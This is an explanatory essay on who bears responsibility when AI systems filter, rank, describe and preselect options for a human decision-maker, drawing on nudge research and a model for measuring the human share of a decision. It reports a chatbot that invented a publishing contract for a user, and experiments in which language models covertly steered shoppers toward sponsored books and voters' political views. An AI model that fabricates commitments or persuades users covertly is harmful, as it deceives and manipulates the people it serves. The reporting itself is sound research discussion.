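# Who is responsible when an AI system shapes the options and a human makes the final choice

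## What does it mean for an AI system to shape a choice that a person makes?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare decisions that a person then makes, such as whether to hire an applicant or grant a loan. The system sorts the options, shows some of them to the person and recommends one, and the person picks or approves. The system's role can range from tidying a list to determining nearly everything that matters in the decision, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

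For example, an AI system screens eight applicants for a job and shows the hiring manager two of them. It describes both by the criteria it weighted most heavily, and one name is already ticked when the page opens. The manager reads the page and clicks "approve". The manager is the final chooser, the person who selects or approves the outcome. The company that built the system is its designer. The employer, which bought the system and set the conditions under which managers use it, is its deployer. The option set is the options the manager sees, which here are two of the eight applicants.

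The same arrangement is common in other fields. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who studies a risk score before approving a loan and a procurement director who picks from a ranked list of suppliers. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, describes medical systems that suggest diagnoses and flag anomalies, while clinicians make the final decision and are accountable for it.

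### From eight applicants to one click

The manager's click is the last of seven steps in the decision: defining the problem, gathering information, filtering the options, ranking them, presenting the trade-offs, setting a default and making the final choice.

Before any application arrives, someone has to turn "a good hire" into something a computer can calculate. The designer might use the predicted chance that a new employee stays for two years, or a resemblance to staff who earned good reviews. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that an AI system's authority often begins with such translations, as when merit becomes a score or need becomes a predicted cost, and that each one involves a judgement about what matters. The manager then receives a score whose meaning other people have fixed. The manager can object to the score in a meeting, but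 can't choose a different definition on the approval page.

The system then collects the information that the score requires, from sources such as CVs and an online test, and ignores the rest, such as a former colleague's opinion. The manager still has real discretion here, because a phone call or an interview can bring in facts that the system lacks. But the manager will only look for such facts about candidates the system has listed.

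Filtering removes six of the eight applicants, so the manager sees only one of 28 possible pairs. If the interface has a "show all" button, the manager can see the other six with a click. Otherwise, the manager can only turn down both applicants and ask for a new list, and can't tell whether the old one left out somebody better.

A simple way to filter is to score all eight, rank them and keep the top two. Filtering and ranking then use the same score, so an error in it distorts both. The manager can easily prefer the second name to the first when there are only two, but long lists are different. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, notes that search engine users are free to go through every result but tend to visit only those on the first page or two.

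The way a system describes the options also affects how a person weighs trade-offs. Suppose that the first applicant has ten years' experience, and the second has five but has trained new staff. If the system gave most weight to experience, the page leads with experience and the first applicant looks like the clear choice. This raises the salience of experience, meaning how strongly it draws attention. The manager may care more about training, but can act on that only if the description mentions it or the manager opens the full application. Some weighing is unavoidable. *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), a textbook chapter, points out that any system that selects among actions must make assumptions, stated or unstated, about costs and values. Designers can at least show users those assumptions. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, recommends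 that a system display the trade-offs and let the user adjust the weights, instead of merging everything into one opaque score.

The tick beside one name is a default, the option that is already selected or takes effect if the person does nothing. The manager can move the tick in a second, but people tend to leave defaults unchanged, though how strongly varies a good deal from case to case. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes a parallel in teaching software. Making hints the default after repeated errors shifts effective control towards accepting the system's help, while requiring learners to ask for a hint leaves more of the decision with them. The employer could likewise have the page open with neither name ticked.

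The manager still makes the final choice, which is to approve, switch to the other applicant or, if the page allows it, refuse both. Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce a widely used scale of automation with ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. The hiring page fits three of those levels at once because it offers a narrowed selection (level 3), suggests one option (level 4) and carries out the decision if the manager approves (level 5). A single level also would not cover the earlier steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the hiring example, the system does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, and the manager's formal power begins only at the selection.

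### Choice architecture and nudges

Behavioural scientists had names for part of this well before AI systems began doing it. Choice architecture is the way somebody presents options to a person: which ones appear, in what order, with what description and with what default. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call anyone who organises the context in which other people decide a "choice architect". Their example is an imaginary director of school cafeterias who finds that children are more likely to eat food placed at eye level, or at the beginning or end of the line. The director cannot avoid influencing them, because the food has to go somewhere and even a random order would favour some dishes. Nor can the director copy what the children would choose "on their own", because what they choose depends on the order. Similarly, the hiring page must put one of the two names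 first.

Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the related idea of the nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it easily and cheaply. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, whereas a ban on junk food isn't one because it forbids an option.

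By this definition, the tick on the hiring page is a nudge. The filter is harder to classify because, as Mills and Sætra (2022) observe in *The autonomous choice architect*, a choice architect as traditionally understood cannot add or remove options. Thaler and colleagues similarly distinguish a restaurant's chef, who decides what to serve, from the person who writes the menu, but the hiring system both selects the options and presents them.

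If the page has a "show all" button, the employer can reply that the filter only makes two applicants easier to see. Mills makes this argument about the Facebook News Feed, which selects roughly 300 of about 1,500 posts a day for a user and leaves the rest open to anyone who looks for them. The argument works less well for a manager who has twenty vacancies to fill and no time to look. If there is no button, "nudge" is the wrong word, because the system has removed six options.

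### What AI adds to a printed form

An employer could have done some of this on paper by having a clerk pick out two applications and type a recommendation on top. But a printed form is the same for every reader and doesn't change after printing.

Yeung, a legal scholar, compares a speed hump with the navigation function of Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. The hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, whereas Google Maps uses live data on the car's position and the traffic to recalculate as soon as the driver ignores an instruction. Yeung calls this second kind of guidance a "hypernudge". The software revises each person's choice environment as that person's behaviour changes, sends data back to the environment's designer, and adjusts to trends across all users. A hiring system built like this could detect that one manager approves candidates faster when the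 description mentions a degree, and start listing degrees first for that manager alone. Hypernudges can also reach far more people, since a speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of users at once. Yeung considers hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but bases this on how they work and not on a measurement of their effect.

An AI system can also shape a choice through conversation. Ji recounts the case of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time and shared them with a chatbot. Over some months the chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent and sign. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had made up both the appointment and the contract. The conversation itself made publication seem possible,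 without a list of options or a preselected choice, and nothing in the cafeteria example works this way. Ji concedes that the case is extreme, and a single case cannot show how common such influence is.

Milder forms are easier to imagine at work. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe "mixed-initiative" systems, which can start an exchange, suggest which problem needs solving now and keep learning about the user. A hiring assistant of this type might offer to book an interview with the first applicant before the manager has read about the second.

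AI also presents options in ways that no individual chose. Mills and Sætra give the example of a restaurant that at first shows one digital menu until five o'clock and a different one in the evening. A person designed both menus and the switch between them, so the automation changes little. The restaurant then moves its menus to an app, gives a deep learning system (software that finds its own patterns in large amounts of data) all its customer data, and sets the goal of maximising long-term profit. Each customer now gets a personal menu that nobody at the restaurant or the software company picked for them, and that nobody can explain. People did choose the goal and the data, and they chose to use such a system. Whether that makes them responsible for each menu depends partly on what "responsible" means.

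### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a reckless and incompetent captain whose ship sank. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) retells it, the word "responsibility" refers variously to the cause of the sinking and to the captain's incompetence, duties and liability. The word has a similar range of meanings when people ask who is responsible for a hiring decision. Suppose the strongest applicant was one of the six whom the manager never saw. The system had given this person a low score because of a two-year career break, and the applicant complains.

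Causal responsibility is how much a party contributed to the outcome, whether or not it deserves blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The low score, the list of two and the manager's approval together sufficed to give the job to someone else, and without the approval nobody would have got it, so the manager is a cause. The system, the designer who defined the score and the employer who put it to use are also causes by this test. The test shows whether each party is a cause, but not how much each contributed. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a quantity, and conclude that a person working with a far more capable system contributes little to the outcome, even when the person's formal role is a major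 one.

Every outcome has many causes, so causation alone cannot identify one party to hold responsible. The philosopher Nicole Vincent, whose analysis the same blog post summarises, argues that duties determine which party is responsible. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and the manager's task is to choose who to hire. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the manager can see only two of the eight candidates, a duty to choose between those two meets these criteria, but a duty to make sure that the best of the eight gets the job does not.

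Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. For Porter and colleagues, a person who helped cause an outcome is morally responsible for it only if they could in practice have done otherwise, did not act in ignorance and could have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The manager could have refused both applicants, so they had some ability to do otherwise. But they may have had no way of learning about the career break, unless people had been saying that the system marked applicants down for such things. In this framework the AI system cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently, but the designer and the employer can be.

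Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the head of personnel asks why the applicant with the career break lost out, the manager has to answer, even if he or she cannot see how the system produced its list. *From Tool to Agent* reports a starker arrangement, in which the system held the authority over a decision and workers had to explain it to customers. Bader's article for the World Economic Forum makes the related point that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Being accountable in this sense does not imply guilt, since a manager can give a full explanation that satisfies everyone.

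Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to accept a penalty. Porter and colleagues explain that in common law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim succeeds if one party breached a duty of care it owed another, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Other rules require less, and some laws depend on how real the human's part in the decision was. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that under strict and vicarious liability, a party can be liable regardless of its moral responsibility. Vicarious liability typically makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that it can reach a party that made no causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is consistent with this only if the cause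 can be someone else's act. In the hiring case, then, the manager might have to explain the decision and the employer might have to pay for it, but whether either deserved blame would still be an open question.

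## How much do the options shown, their order and the default affect the outcome?

The hiring system filters the applicants, ranks the ones it keeps, describes them and ticks one name by default. Dozens of experiments have tested the effect of defaults, but the best guide to filtering is a theoretical model from 1978.

Many of the experiments report a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

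### Filtering

A filter's effect on the outcome depends on which applicants it removes. If it kept two of the eight at random, it would lose the best applicant three times out of four, but if its score closely matched the manager's judgement, it would rarely lose the best applicant and would save hours of reading.

The risk grows when whoever makes the list and whoever chooses from it want different things. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled such a case in 1978, in which an official decides which spending proposal goes to a vote. The official, or "agenda setter", makes a single proposal. The voters can accept or refuse it but can't amend it, and if they refuse, spending is set at a fallback level that everyone knows in advance.

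Suppose one reviewer takes the place of the voters. The reviewer wants to spend 50, refusal means spending 20, and the proposer wants to spend as much as possible. The reviewer prefers whichever of two amounts is closer to 50. Refusal is 30 away, so the reviewer prefers any amount between 20 and 80 to refusal. The proposer therefore asks for just under 80, say 79. The reviewer accepts, because 79 is 29 too high while 20 is 30 too low.

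The reviewer was free to refuse and made no mistake, yet the outcome is 79 instead of the 50 they would have picked if they could name any amount. The right to refuse still limits the proposer, since it stops them from asking for 100. How much it limits them depends on the fallback, which is the amount that applies if the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer wants *b* and the fallback is a lower amount *q*, the highest proposal they will accept is just under 2*b* − *q*. When the reviewer wants 50, the proposer gets just under 60 with a fallback of 40, and just under 100 with a fallback of 0. The proposer therefore gets more when the fallback is worse for the reviewer.

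A longer list doesn't necessarily help. If the proposer offers 79 and 10, the reviewer still takes 79. The reviewer needs an option near 50, or an easy way to ask for another list. Similarly, turning down both applicants leaves a post empty for some weeks, so a manager may accept anyone who is better than no one.

The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the reviewer wants. A proposer who is unsure has to ask for less or risk a refusal, though a system that records each reviewer's past approvals could reduce that uncertainty. The model also assumes that the proposer and the reviewer have conflicting aims. An AI system has no wish to spend money, but its designer can give it an objective, such as maximising sales, that conflicts with what the reviewer wants. The model's result is an upper limit on how much control of the options can change the outcome, and actual effects may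 be much smaller.

Experiments that change the options themselves, but not how they are presented, can produce large effects. The Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) describes one from a university cafeteria. On five days out of ten, researchers secretly made a pasta dish 50% larger at the same price, and customers ate far more of it. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) puts the effect on the calories in the whole meal at about *d* = 0.80. Customers could choose whether to order the pasta but not how big the portion was. For that reason, Barbara Rolls, who led the study, objects to calling it a nudge.

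### Ranking

Ranking leaves every option available, so its effect depends on how far people read. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this effect in an online bookshop. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495. The software classed a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, but most participants did not know this.

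One group used an ordinary search engine that showed ten results per page, with the two sponsored books at the top. Another group described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time. For each request, the chatbot showed the five closest matches in a swipeable row, with the sponsored book first and a neutral description under each title.

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. With the search engine, 22.4% did, which is within the range of chance. With the chatbot, 26.8% did, which is more than chance would produce but not significantly more than with the search engine. Putting a book first had no significant effect in the search engine and at most a small one in the chat.

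The lists were short, though, and swiping through five books takes a few seconds. The participants were also choosing something for themselves that they knew a lot about. The search engine moved sponsored books only within a page, so the experiment did not test moving a book from the first page to the fifth. Yeung observes that people rarely look past the first page or two of search results, which suggests that such a move would matter more. For a manager with a list of two, order probably matters least of the four influences.

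The way options are grouped can also affect what people choose. Data Colada describes an experiment in which 750 people chose a dinner from an imaginary restaurant menu. They chose vegetarian dishes less often when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section (*d* = −0.24). That section also came last, so the order might have caused the difference, but a later experiment that balanced the order found an effect in the same direction.

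### Describing the trade-offs

Classic framing experiments present the same gamble as either a chance of gain or a risk of loss. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an average framing effect of *d* = 0.31 on risky choices. These experiments typically change a few words and show everyone in a group the same text, whereas a chatbot can write a new description for each person and each option.

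When Salvi and colleagues instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, keeping the chat interface and the books' position the same, the share who chose one rose from 26.8% to 61.2%. The researchers also ran a version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another in which they told the model to hide its intent.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
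|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The persuading models praised sponsored books glowingly almost every time and often tied them to what the reader had said. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about a non-sponsored one. Outright fabrication was rare. The models also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and this had the strongest association with readers choosing a sponsored book, ahead of personalisation. The link may not be causal, because the models picked their techniques to suit each conversation and some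 readers may have been easier to persuade from the start. But it suggests that a hiring page could steer a manager without saying anything false, by giving the first applicant a warm paragraph and the second two dry lines.

The labels made little difference. Participants in the labelled version read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each one. More than half still chose a sponsored book, and the 5.7-point drop from the unlabelled version could easily be chance. The labelled version ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups are slightly less comparable than groups within a single run. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot argued.

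When the model hid its intent, it toned down the personal appeals and gave the other books fuller descriptions. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, which was still well above the share with placement alone.

Few participants noticed that the chatbot favoured sponsored products. The researchers asked whether it had favoured any products and, if so, which. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias under open persuasion, and 14.6% did under concealed persuasion. Those in the open group who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted (80.1%). Detection accuracy, the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored, was only 17.9% across the whole open group because anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

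After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the versions did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion version, and hardly at all among people who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, since most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

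The experiment shows that a chatbot can settle a choice between similar options when the stakes are low. In every version, most participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few of them cared much about their choice. In the chat versions, the sponsored book was a random pick from the five closest matches to the request, so a participant who took it probably lost little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot could talk a manager into hiring a clearly weaker applicant.

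### Covert persuasion in everyday use

An experiment on political opinion found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the participants at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

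Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale. That would be a shift of about one percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The chatbots could clearly persuade these voters, so the covert version must have failed for a reason other than a lack of persuasive ability.

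This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had picked basic income because it relates to work and money, which people often discuss. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard anything about it from the chatbot. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

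The argument's rarity does not fully explain its small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too weak to persuade. In this group, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the others did and was a little less willing to keep using it.

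The book buyers had asked the chatbot for help with the decision it was steering. The voters came across a remark about basic income while they were discussing something else, and nobody asked them to decide anything on the spot. A hiring page is like the bookshop because it describes the applicants every time the manager has a choice to make. The manager is therefore not protected by the lack of opportunities that limited covert persuasion in the political experiment.

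### Defaults

Defaults have the strongest evidence of the four. In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets from earlier studies, covering 73,675 people. They compared how often people took an option when they had to opt out of it with how often they took it when they had to opt in. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, people took the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default.

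This average comes from comparing two opposite defaults, "yes unless you object" and "no unless you ask". An employer who ticks one name instead of leaving both boxes empty makes a smaller change, which probably has a smaller effect. The meta-analysis excluded studies that compared a default with a forced choice. Its search ended in May 2017, so it also cannot show whether people treat a default from a modern AI system differently.

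The effect of the default varied widely. Of the 58 data sets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the studies.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations of why defaults work:

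- **Ease.** Keeping the preselected option takes less effort than changing it.
- **Implied endorsement.** People read the default as advice from whoever set it. They follow it less when they distrust that party.
- **Reference point.** People treat the default as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose in switching.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when the design implied an endorsement or made the option look like the status quo. The ease of keeping the default made no measurable difference. However, the ratings were rough, and few of the studies varied the difficulty of switching, which can differ a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised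 statement.

Changing the tick on the hiring page takes one click, so ease can explain little of the default's effect. The default more likely works through endorsement, because the tick comes from a system the employer bought to identify good applicants. A manager who has seen the system make silly recommendations would presumably pay less attention to it.

At work, a recommendation can also become a default because colleagues treat it as one, even if the software doesn't preselect it. In *From Tool to Agent*, the interview study of 16 workers, a director of recruiting says that the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point". The team usually goes along with it, and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

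The agenda-setter model illustrates this effect. Suppose defending a refusal is as bad for the reviewer as being another 10 away from the preferred amount. Refusal is now as bad as being 40 away instead of 30, so the reviewer accepts anything up to just under 90. The proposer gains 10 without changing the options or hiding anything.

Other workplaces in *From Tool to Agent* had different norms. Doctors treated checking and overriding the system as part of their job. At a multinational chain, a crew member said that staff followed the automated schedule for a while after an inspector complained, and then went back to doing what they liked. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these patterns are, but they suggest that how closely people follow the same kind of recommendation can depend on what happens to those who ignore it.

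### The dispute over nudge research

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Changing the structure of the options, such as by setting a default, worked better than changing how they were described or reminding people of what they already intended to do.

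Critics replied that this average was far too high because of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are published more often than those without. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for it and got an average of 0.04. The average effect of changing descriptions fell from 0.25 to zero. For changes to structure, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, which leaves open whether they work on average. Despite the paper's title, its overall result favours neither an effect nor its absence. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They said their scepticism did not extend to defaults.

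Data Colada objected to both sides, arguing that the average does not predict the effect of any one nudge because the pooled studies were so different. Those studies included text messages telling teenagers to go to bed and a "dish of the day" label on a vegetarian meal. An average of zero would also mean that either well-known effects, such as those of defaults, are not real or other nudges backfire badly enough to cancel them out.

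Replication Index reanalysed the data in September 2026 and traced much of the disagreement to the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. The correction methods rely on this assumption. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so when these methods place the curve's centre near zero, they imply that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided pattern, in which most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot. The published results alone are not enough to tell which is right. Using a method that doesn't assume symmetry, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 among the positive results, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

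Complete records of trials avoid part of this problem because nobody has selected which results to report. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two government-linked "nudge units", covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. Those trials mostly tested letters, reminders and simpler wording, and the main analysis excluded changes to the default.

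*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly low average effect across 269 meta-analyses, 0.063 after correction, though its data also covered financial incentives and training. A highlighted line of text on the hiring page will therefore probably have little effect, but the doubts about nudging are a poor reason to dismiss the tick.

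The estimate of 0.68 for defaults has weaknesses too, and the true average could well be lower. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

### When shaping is strong and when it is weak

The evidence suggests that a system shapes outcomes most when the person cannot see the alternatives and refusing to choose would cause problems. For example, a manager who needs to fill a vacancy may be shown two candidates, with no way to view the rest. The system can shape this choice without persuading the manager of anything, and a manager who knows the list was filtered still can't see who was left out.

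When all the options are visible, their description matters more than their order, at least in a short list. The description matters most when the options are close in quality and the person has asked the system for help. People with firm preferences appear to be somewhat harder to influence. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a larger effect on consumer choices, and a smaller effect on environmental choices, than on other choices. They suggest that people may hold their consumer preferences less firmly. *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* also reports that a default makes an option seem more valuable, but has limited effect when it conflicts with the person's goals. A manager who has already decided to hire someone who can train new staff should be harder to influence than one with no criteria in mind.

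These tendencies cannot reliably predict the effect of a particular page. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the same nudge can work well in one setting and fail or backfire in another, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. To find out how strongly its own page influences managers, an employer would have to test it, for instance by randomly varying which of the two names is ticked by default.

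## Can the AI system's share of a decision be measured?

A randomised test of the tick measures only the tick's influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a more general figure for the person's share of a decision and the system's. The model works reasonably well when a system advises on a fixed set of options, but it can give badly wrong results when the system also decides what the options are.

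### How the ResQu model works

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits, and a choice among eight has 3 bits, because each doubling adds one. Lopsided choices have less. If a manager approves 90% of applicants, the entropy of the decision is only 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses "approve" will usually be right. For an outcome X whose possible values have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

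H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. In the simplest version of the model, X is the person's action and Y is the system's output, and the human share of the decision is:

Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The human share is zero if the system's output always determines what the person does, because knowing the output leaves no uncertainty about the action. The share is 100% if the person acts independently of the system, because knowing the output doesn't help predict the action.

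Suppose a system recommends hiring half of all applicants and rejecting the other half, and the manager follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. The manager's decision has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, for someone who doesn't know the recommendation, and 0.47 bits for someone who does. The human share is therefore 47%, although the manager departs from the advice in only 10% of cases. The share is so much larger than 10% because the model divides up uncertainty, and even a few unpredictable departures add a lot of uncertainty.

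One can calculate the conditional entropy from records as H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the output taken together. In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer misprint the last term as H(X), which would instead give the uncertainty about the system's output when one knows the person's action.

Douer and Meyer also predict the share before anyone uses the system. Their prediction depends on the sensitivity of the person and of the system, meaning how well each can tell two kinds of case apart, such as defective and intact products. They measure sensitivity as the distance between the averages of the two kinds, in standard deviations. They assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the system is and has the same priorities as its designer. In their example, the human share falls below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double the person's,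 and is close to zero when it is three times the person's. The share is this low even though the person makes the final choice, because a rational person nearly always follows the recommendation of a far more sensitive system.

### Testing the predictions

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, the student saw a rectangle representing a product and accepted or rejected it. Defective products tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic aid had classified the product. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

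For half the students, the lengths overlapped heavily, so their own judgement was weak (a sensitivity of 1). The lengths overlapped less for the other half (a sensitivity of 2.3). Each student completed 100 trials with each of two aids, a weak one that classified 69% of products correctly and a strong one that classified 87% correctly. The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice.

| Student's own judgement | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
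|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model ranked the four conditions correctly, and three of its predictions were within 13 points. But students with weak judgement and a strong aid had a share almost four times the prediction. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

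A high human share therefore does not indicate good judgement. The measure counts every departure from the system's output as the person's contribution, including mistakes, so a manager who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. A manager who studied every application and always reached the same conclusion as the system would have a share of zero, as would one who clicked "approve" without reading, because neither changed any outcome. The manager who studied the applications might have caught an error if the system had made one, but the measure does not reflect that.

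In a second experiment, 30 students with weak judgement used two equally sensitive aids. One was set to match the students' priorities, and the other to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms. This second aid showed red for 80% of products, and only about half of those were defective. The model predicted a human share of 12% with the matching aid and 73% with the other, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. People thus relied less on a capable system when it was set to different priorities from theirs. However, these students learned after every trial whether they had been right. A manager seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and may not notice that the designer's priorities were different.

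Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far too low, as the 12% was. Also, most participants were engineering undergraduates, and the task was much simpler than choosing an employee.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies information theory to writing, where the person goes first and the system produces the result. It compares how improbable a text is for a language model with and without the person's prompt. The more the prompt reduces the improbability, the larger the human contribution. The contribution was highest when the person supplied a full draft for the model to polish, and lower when they supplied only a summary, a title or a subject. Human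 raters compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure about 96% of the time on which text had more human input. However, the comparison left out the closest pairs, which made agreement easier.

### Options that never appear

Douer and Meyer's formula can be applied to the eight applicants, though they don't discuss hiring. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the applicants are numbered from 1 to 8 in the order they applied, and that over many vacancies each number gets the job equally often. The outcome then has an entropy of 3 bits. The system shows the manager a pair that varies between vacancies, and the manager picks either member equally often, so someone who knows the pair is left with 1 bit of uncertainty. The human share is 1 bit out of 3, or one third. This seems about right, since the system narrowed eight applicants to two and the manager narrowed two to one.

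Now suppose the system always shows applicants 1 and 2, perhaps because a fault makes it read only the first two files. The manager still picks each equally often. Only two outcomes occur, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. Knowing which pair was shown doesn't reduce it, because the pair is always the same. The human share is therefore 1 bit out of 1, or 100%, and the system's share is zero, even though the system excluded the other six applicants from every vacancy.

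This happens because entropy measures variation, and an output that never changes can't account for any differences between the manager's decisions. The data also leave out options that the system never shows. If a system never lists anyone with a career break, the records contain no case in which a manager chose or rejected such a person.

The measure also gives surprisingly low figures for defaults. Suppose that managers choose between applicants A and B, and that the page ticks each name half the time. When the tick is beside A, 80% of managers choose A. When it is beside B, 40% do. The calculation has three steps:

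1. Overall, 60% choose A, so the entropy of the choice is 0.971 bits.
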